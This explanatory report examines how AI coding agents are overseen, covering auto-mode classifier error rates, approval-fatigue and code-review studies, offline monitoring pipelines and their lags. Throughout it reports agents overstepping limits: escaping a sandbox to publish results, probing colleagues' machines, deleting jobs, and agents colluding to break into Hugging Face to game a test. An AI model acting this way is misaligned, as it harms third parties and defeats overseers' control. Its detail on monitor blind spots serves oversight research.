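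People also interrupt for reasons that require very different amounts of attention. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which usually requires following the work. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and a glance at the screen is enough to notice that it is stuck. In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

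The study also doesn't measure how many turns needed an interruption. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, the other 91% may have gone well, or nobody may have been watching. Fewer interventions can accompany better work: among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because most turns are short, the average is a poor measure of attention during the rare long ones.

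Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt led to around ten actions on average. At that rate, a new user interrupts roughly once every 200 actions and an experienced user roughly once every 110. In the February study, 0.8% of tool calls on Anthropic's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied to Claude Code, the experienced user would interrupt about as often as the agent did something irreversible, though not necessarily in time to stop it.

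On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its pauses, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for confirmation before an action. These pauses give an inattentive user a reason to look at the work, but only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a test version for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). In this mode, a second language model, called the classifier, checks the actions most likely to do damage before the agent takes them.

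Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. With a few exceptions, it then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder without further review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to the classifier. Each action waits for the classifier's verdict. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

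Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons at length about only the actions that the first flags. It removes most of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
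|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from real work at Anthropic | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because those 52 actions came from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The rate may also have changed since Anthropic measured it, because the classifier was then Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now Sonnet 5.

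In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might tell the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for a shared project). The agent then tries a force push, which overwrites the project's recorded history, and the classifier treats the instruction as permission. If the user read an approval prompt for the force push, she would know that she hadn't meant to allow it.

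The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the results of most tools. Anthropic removes the comments so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. This seems wise, because agents' reports can match their logs poorly. Removing the results keeps hostile text on a web page from influencing the verdict, but it also means the classifier sometimes lacks the facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

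Auto mode might have stopped the edit to the web shop's configuration file, depending on where the file was. If it was in the agent's working folder, the edit would normally have run without reaching the classifier. If it was elsewhere, the classifier would have reviewed the edit, and its default rules block changes to shared infrastructure. The developer could have told the agent at 10:00 to leave shared files alone. The classifier enforces such an instruction, but only for actions that reach it, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. A settings rule forbidding edits to the file would apply in every mode.

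If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action. She can't change either limit.

The limits matter because an agent that may retry indefinitely will eventually find a gap. Suppose it tries different ways of doing something dangerous, and each has an independent 17% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of three attempts passes is

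1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

and for twenty attempts it is about 98%. Real attempts at the same goal would resemble one another, so the classifier would tend to block or allow them together, and the true figures would be lower. False alarms should rarely trigger the fallback by chance. With 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, it would take about 5,000 of them to produce twenty blocks. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems.

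### One dangerous command among many

The fallback assumes that a person will decide better than the classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment comparing the two. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

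The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
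| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They were thus especially likely to approve the commands that auto mode allowed, so their review caught little that auto mode missed.

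Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who saw it late may have differed in other ways. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

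The 13.6% detection rate may not hold for ordinary users. Anthropic commissioned the experiment and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and a developer who could lose a production database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. It missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real actions in the March test.

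Refusing a prompt is also different from reviewing a run. The tester sees one command, usually while she is trying to do something else. A reviewer who opens a finished run can compare the result with the trace, run the code and take as long as she likes. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a stream of single approvals, but it doesn't show how well people would review a run.

Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Some of the difference must come from the nature of plans, since a user can reject a safe plan because she wants a different feature, and asking for a revision is a normal part of planning. Still, users are well placed to judge a plan, because it is a decision about what to build. In Anthropic's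 study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

Anthropic also compared the two forms of approval in real use. A language model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These sessions are closer to everyday work than the experiment, but users had chosen their own modes and tasks. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

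Outside firms also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding runs. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also did better on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, planted hostile instructions in material that the agent would read. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But in bypass mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one attempt in 720, so the result is much better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

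### Finished code with a silent defect

Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and leaves the user to check whether the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers do this. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three.

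In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made an automatic check fail, and one with a "silent" defect that passed the check. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but the researchers had told them that it covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. After a $40 charge and a $40 refund, the code would give a total of $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the mistake, and a test with a cancelled charge would miss it. The participant had to think of refunds, test one and recognise that the total was wrong.

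The researchers traced how far each person got.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test or question | 26 |
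| Fixed it in another way | 2 |
| Total | 71 |

Almost all participants did some extra checking, so most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. Some asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests, without considering what those tests left out.

They were seldom aware of the problem. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A careful reviewer could therefore look idle in a log of clicks and keystrokes, which is another reason to be cautious about treating interruptions as a measure of attention.

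Beginner Python programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, and advanced ones fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, although the sample of 36 people was too small to rule one out. The experienced users in Anthropic's February study may similarly have learned when to redirect Claude without getting better at finding its mistakes.

Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, after seeing how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the requirements. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped.

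A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for only a short time. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed one of 11. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, a long run of successful work from an agent would leave users poorly prepared to notice an error.

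The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. For these reasons, the 39% isn't a general detection rate. Anthropic's 13.6% isn't one either, and the two aren't comparable because the testers had to refuse one obviously dangerous command, whereas these programmers had several minutes to find a subtle mistake.

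### Software before the act, people afterwards

By default, Claude Code now uses software to check risky actions before they run, while people choose the goal, interrupt when they notice a problem and review the finished work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) names after-the-fact auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as the key practices of agent oversight. Auto mode leaves all three to the user.

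The division makes sense because a classifier can check the hundredth command as carefully as the first, and in Anthropic's experiment its detection rate did not fall as sessions got longer. A command it blocks also does no damage, however late the user returns. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

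Human review is harder to maintain. Anthropic says auto mode users in its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase. But a reviewer who receives 25% more work in the same time has a fifth less time for each item, and the programmers who found silent defects needed more time.

Late review suits edits inside a project because version control keeps the earlier files. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. A user can stay in auto mode and add a rule that requires a prompt for particular commands, such as sending code to a shared repository. A few prompts about actions the user has chosen should be easier to read properly than hundreds about everything, although the experiment did not test this.

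In September 2026, Claude Code started in auto mode only on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when a person uses the agent through a terminal or the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this for the version its editors checked on 12 November. Scripts that run the agent without a person present start in Manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for it in advance.

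Scripts can still select auto mode, but the fallback for scripted runs has become weaker. In March, a scripted run ended after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, because there was nobody to ask. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent continue after its twentieth blocked attempt.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight, and on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. A user who now starts in auto mode gets fewer prompts and probably fewer questions, so she has to decide when to look. The February figures describe people who began by approving each action, so we can't tell from them whether someone who never did that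 will learn to interrupt at the right time.

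## How AI companies review their own internal agents

The companies that build AI agents run too many of them internally for people to decide when to look at each one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have other AI models read stored transcripts of the agents' sessions and pass the most worrying ones to people. The companies call this form of after-the-fact review "offline monitoring".

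### From transcript to decision

Software records each of the agent's sessions. Another AI model, called the monitor, reads the transcript and flags it if something looks suspicious. Filters discard flags that look like common false alarms, and people read the rest. Somebody then decides whether to stop the agent, undo its work, restrict its access or do nothing.

Reviewers can miss a harmful session at any of these stages. In the following invented example, agents produce 1,000 harmful sessions, and every stage handles most of them correctly.

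| Stage | Share that continues | Harmful sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| Software records the session and sends it to the monitor | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 810 |
| The filters keep the flag | 80% | 648 |
| A reader recognises the problem | 85% | 551 |
| Somebody responds adequately | 90% | 496 |

The share that the company deals with properly is the product of the five rates:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50

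Half the harmful sessions get through. A perfect monitor would raise the share caught only to 55%. If the company published only the monitor's 90% figure, outsiders would greatly overestimate how well the pipeline works.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate describes the sessions that reach that stage. A monitor tends to catch obvious cases, so reviewers may do better on flagged transcripts than on a random selection of harmful ones. Testing each stage on its own set of examples could therefore give the wrong result. It is more reliable to send known attacks through the whole process and count how many a person acts on.

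### Anthropic's monitors and filters

Anthropic described its review pipeline in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company relies on this pipeline mainly for actions that it can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of what it learns by catching them.

One of its two monitors reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. It covers all such output from most employees' sessions with the most common agent programs. The other monitor also reads the conversation that led up to each output, which gives it more context but also more text to process. It reads 25% of the outputs in which a common agent program takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything. It also reads whatever the first monitor flags.

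A 25% sample of actions covers much more than a quarter of the sessions, because most sessions contain many actions. If the software samples each action independently with probability q, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of n actions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 25%, the chance is 94% for a session of ten actions. With q at 0.2%, it is 2% for ten actions and 18% for a hundred. The timing of the harmful action also matters. Each sample includes the conversation so far, so an early action can appear in many of the samples the monitor reads, but the last action can appear in only one.

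The low sampling rate has already mattered, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a later report. The blogger notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models largely because of cyber incidents, all of which occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

In another case in the August report, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no transcript to confirm this. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to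 most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

Filters then reduce the flags to a number that people can handle. Anthropic's software removes common false alarms and summarises the remaining transcripts in layers to bring out the most concerning actions. Pistillo and colleagues report that by August the monitors were flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, or roughly one for every 2,000 flagged.

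That proportion isn't evidence of failure, since most flags are presumably false alarms and no company could read them all. But the 50 need to include the worst ones, because if the filters discard a real attack, the researchers won't know there was anything to find. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

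Anthropic has tested the monitors themselves more thoroughly. The table shows some results for two versions of the monitor that reads the whole conversation. The early version gave its verdict immediately, and the later one reasoned first.

| Test material | Early version caught | Later version caught |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
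| An internal test set with 400,000 harmless tokens added in front | 77% | 87% |
| Ten attack strategies that took a human tester moderate effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The tester's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |

A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways past Anthropic's monitors. A monitor's detection rate depends on how good the attack is, so one that catches every synthetic attack may catch almost none of a skilled tester's best attempts. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses unless the prompt describes them, which is partly why it left the details out of its public report.

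The early version caught 81% of the internal test set after 200,000 harmless tokens and 77% after 400,000. The later version caught 87% at both lengths, so it seems to handle long records better. However, neither test comes close to the length of a run that lasts for days.

Monitoring real use can catch problems that tests before release miss. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, a round of tests meant to expose such models, missed the problem because it never triggered this behaviour, but monitoring examined the behaviour and detected it. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to hide its behaviour from monitors, so a stealthier model might have escaped both.

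### What outsiders can judge

In its 2026 assessment *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined what companies have published about how they review their internal agents' actions. It knew of only two companies that had published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how effective either company's monitoring was overall.

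Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how many of these its monitors flag, but not how many pass the filters and reach a person. In the invented pipeline above, this would be like publishing the monitor's 90% but not the filters' 80%.

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions and employees notice the ten most blatant cases. If the monitor catches those ten and 30 others, it has caught everything the employees caught but missed 60 of the 100 sessions.

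GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output that they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring pipeline sends to human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that companies make sure synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

With the first three figures, an outsider could estimate most of the product in the invented example. As METR's results show, the estimate's value would depend on whether the company followed the last recommendation. A company could get an excellent score by testing its pipeline only on attacks that the monitor catches easily.

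The lag could mislead in a similar way, because a company can measure it only for attacks it detects. If the monitor finds half the attacks within ten minutes and never finds the rest, the average lag is still under ten minutes, so readers need to see the detection rate as well. The lag also leaves out the part of the oversight latency that comes after detection.

Someone would also have to check the published figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies, where they could see which flags reach a reviewer, how quickly, and how many the filters discard first. This work can be expensive. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to go through. They planned to spend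 two days on site but spent six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing. A routine check would presumably cost less, but an assessor would have to repeat it because companies keep changing their monitoring.

Human reviewers need testing too. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of them comparable to the tests of monitors, and suggest planting known flaws among the agents' work. US airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that screeners examine. Such tests probably overstate everyday performance, since reviewers who suspect a test are likely to pay closer attention.

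### From the flag to the stop

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay in these pipelines into three lags: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. Their example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September. The monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that.

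The total is 168 minutes, 150 of them after a person had started to look. At TraceLab's average of 2.5 tool calls a minute, one agent would take 420 actions in the full 168 minutes. GovAI's measure, the lag between attack and detection, would have been only 15 minutes, or 18 if detection means that a person has seen the flag. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's public statements that the company expects staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes, a fifth of the time it took in this case.

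At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is new. Most agents will have finished long before then, so the review comes too late to stop anything except in the longest runs. It can still lead Anthropic to undo a change or alter the agents' access.

A sudden increase in flags could lengthen the wait. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 trajectories a week, the backlog would take years to clear, though the exact figure is 100 weeks, or just under two years. But Anthropic's filters already reduce 100,000 weekly flags to about 50, so another 5,000 would overwhelm reviewers only if most of them passed the filters. Reviewers could also group flags from the same incident and stop the agents responsible without first reading all 5,000 transcripts. The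 more plausible danger is that a surge pushes an unrelated attack out of the 50 or so trajectories that people review that week.

Reviewers can make bad decisions even when they have no backlog. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who studied public documents. The researchers warn that an agent usually submits its code with its own explanation, and that a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to accept it. The agents' code and tests also accumulate in the codebase, where reviewers use them to judge what is normal. If the agents consistently miss a certain kind of problem, their tests will miss it too.

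The researchers also point out that a company may start using a new model before anyone has adapted the monitor to it. The analysis is based on the companies' descriptions of their procedures, so it identifies possible failures but not how often they occur.

Help Net Security reports that both companies review a session only after it ends, about 30 minutes later at OpenAI. By then somebody may have merged the agent's code. The wait is short after a coding request that takes less than a minute, but in a long session the early actions go unreviewed for much longer. If an agent works for three days and does something harmful on the first morning, the review would flag it almost three days later, and by then the agent could have taken more than 10,000 further actions.

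### A monitor that can pause the run

OpenAI met this problem with a model it had built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when a limited group of employees used the model, including its failures. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

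This model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user. In one test, it found a faster way to train a small language model, as asked. It had been told to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but under the public benchmark's rules, participants were to submit results to a shared code site. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, found one and published its result.

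OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this couldn't make the information private again because other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the submission, including one by a competitor's model. As far as OpenAI reports, nobody was harmed.

In other cases, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. An approval system that looks at one action at a time will miss this. OpenAI concluded that a monitor also has to consider where a sequence of actions is leading.

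The company paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, because models had been forgetting them, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

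A pause of this kind blocks everything the agent would do next, but it doesn't undo the actions that led to the alarm, which may already have taken effect. In the benchmark test, the model spent an hour trying to get out, so a monitor that read the trajectory every ten minutes would have had about six chances to stop it before it published anything. Periodic review wouldn't help if an agent's first unexpected action did serious damage. Claude Code's auto mode might block that action but could miss a harmful sequence of steps that each look harmless.

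### Testing with re-runs

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI re-ran the model in a small number of situations where it had previously misbehaved, which it called replaying. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and that it judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It doesn't give the number of situations, actions or misses.

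Recordings of the original failures would have been stronger evidence than re-runs of how well the monitor detects misbehaviour, because every recorded failure happened. If OpenAI gave the monitor 20 such recordings and it flagged 18, OpenAI would know that it had missed two. In a re-run, the model may not repeat the failure, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, citing randomness and its imperfect reconstruction of the original environments.

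Suppose 20 re-runs produce the old misbehaviour only eight times, and the monitor catches seven. We can't learn from the other 12 runs whether the monitor would have caught the original failures. Somebody also has to read each new run to find out what the model did, since there is no longer a known failure to look for, and any misbehaviour they overlook won't be counted as a miss by the monitor.

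The result is harder to interpret because OpenAI had also trained the model to behave better, and the account doesn't make clear which version OpenAI used in the re-runs. If it was the new one, some of the improvement may have come from the training. And if the designers built the monitor with these failures in mind, it may do worse on failures they have never seen.

The small number of situations also makes the miss rate uncertain. If the re-runs produced ten serious actions and the monitor caught all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

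A recording is enough to test whether the monitor would have raised an alarm, but only a re-run can show what the agent would have done next. OpenAI needed live runs to find out whether the pause stopped the model. The best test would use recordings to measure detection and re-runs to check the intervention.

OpenAI gives three examples of the low-severity misses. The model started a second agent session with fewer restrictions than the job needed. It explored other machines its user controlled and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out.

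The last attempt looks minor mainly because it failed. If the same command had run on a machine where colleagues had work in progress, they could have lost that work. When a company tests a monitor, it should record what the agent attempted as well as what damage it did, because the next attempt may succeed.

OpenAI then restored limited access. After several weeks, it hadn't observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring could detect such circumvention.

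### What an earlier stop costs

Reviewing a run after it ends and pausing it midway require different compromises.

| | After-the-fact pipeline | Trajectory monitor that can pause |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | About 30 minutes after the session for OpenAI's monitor; up to a week for Anthropic's human readers | Can act during the run; OpenAI hasn't published its response times |
| Context | The finished run, and earlier or later runs if somebody links them | The run so far |
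| Computing cost | One reading of each transcript, or of a sample | Repeated readings as the run grows |
| Interruption | None for the agent | The agent waits until the user responds |

A finished run gives a reviewer more evidence than a partial one. An agent that copies a file to a new folder may be making a backup or preparing to send the file elsewhere. A monitor that reads the run halfway through has to guess which, while the rest of the transcript may show it. A company that stores transcripts can also review them again with a better monitor. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic mistakenly left its biological-weapons classifiers off from May 2025 to April 2026 for outside contractors who were rating its models, and the same setting stopped it from logging flags. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised tests, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic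 found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

Neither design automatically connects separate sessions. This matters for cases like the model that Anthropic trained to sabotage code only after several sessions. A monitor that reads one trajectory would see the bugs, but it might miss how the memory file had set them up.

A monitor that reads the run repeatedly also uses more computing power. Suppose it reads the whole record so far at m equal intervals, and the finished record has L tokens. Altogether it reads

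L(m + 1)/2

tokens. In a run of 1,000 actions, one reading at the end costs L. Reading after every 100 actions costs 5.5 times as much, and reading after every action costs about 500 times as much. Developers can reduce this by storing earlier computations or replacing old text with a summary, but a summary may leave out the detail that explains a later action. Reading less often is cheaper but increases exposure. With a check every 100 actions, an agent working at TraceLab's average rate could continue for 40 minutes after a harmful step before the monitor read about it.

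OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power this particular monitor uses. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the company had accepted a 20% computing overhead for new safety monitoring. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning so that it could intervene sooner. It also widened its monitoring coverage during a two-week pause in some of its training, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The 20% overhead may therefore cover much more than the trajectory monitor.

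In an after-the-fact pipeline, a false alarm takes up a reader's or filter's time while the agent keeps working, but a false alarm from a trajectory monitor stops useful work until the user responds, which could take all night. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions.

Long runs are particularly vulnerable, because every reading is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the monitor reads a run 50 times and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause is

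1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If one run in 100 contains serious misbehaviour, the user would face about 39 pauses caused by false alarms for each justified pause, at best. People who see mostly false alarms may start to resume the agent out of habit, much as users came to approve Claude Code's permission prompts. The user also wants the task finished, which gives her a motive to believe that nothing is wrong. It would therefore make sense to send serious alarms to a second person who has no stake in the task.

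The large majority of sessions last only minutes, so the agent has usually finished before anybody could respond to an alert, and the ability to pause it adds little. Reviewing these sessions afterward takes fewer resources and interrupts nobody. Pausing is worthwhile when an agent works for hours or days, provided that the monitor checks the record often enough and somebody is available to respond to the alert.

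## OpenAI agent intrusions discovered days or months afterwards

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published its account of the monitor that can pause a run. The same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had begun breaking into Hugging Face nine days earlier. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had already shut them out and reported the break-in to law enforcement. In August, OpenAI learned that another of its agents had got into an Australian government website in June.

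### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through a shared internal server and began leaving one another messages there.

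About 1,200 agents used this message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They apparently wanted to find out how the test was scored. They had already found passing answers, but didn't trust them because they expected a program to check their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such program.

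The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and copied private data and four private code repositories over the next two days.

| Stage | July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| Detection by the victim | By 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| Disclosure by the victim | 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose |
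| Detection by the developer | 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection |
| Response by the developer | 19–25 | OpenAI stops the test, then all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| Disclosure by the developer | 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were behind the attack |

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that even the FBI heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

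OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the intrusion if Hugging Face had not disclosed it. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned agents tampering with OpenAI's infrastructure, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the same storage account.

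### Warnings before the attack

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier.

| Date | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the shared server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
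| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the server, which had failed the night before | Responders took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the known gaps; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by the server's accounts | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

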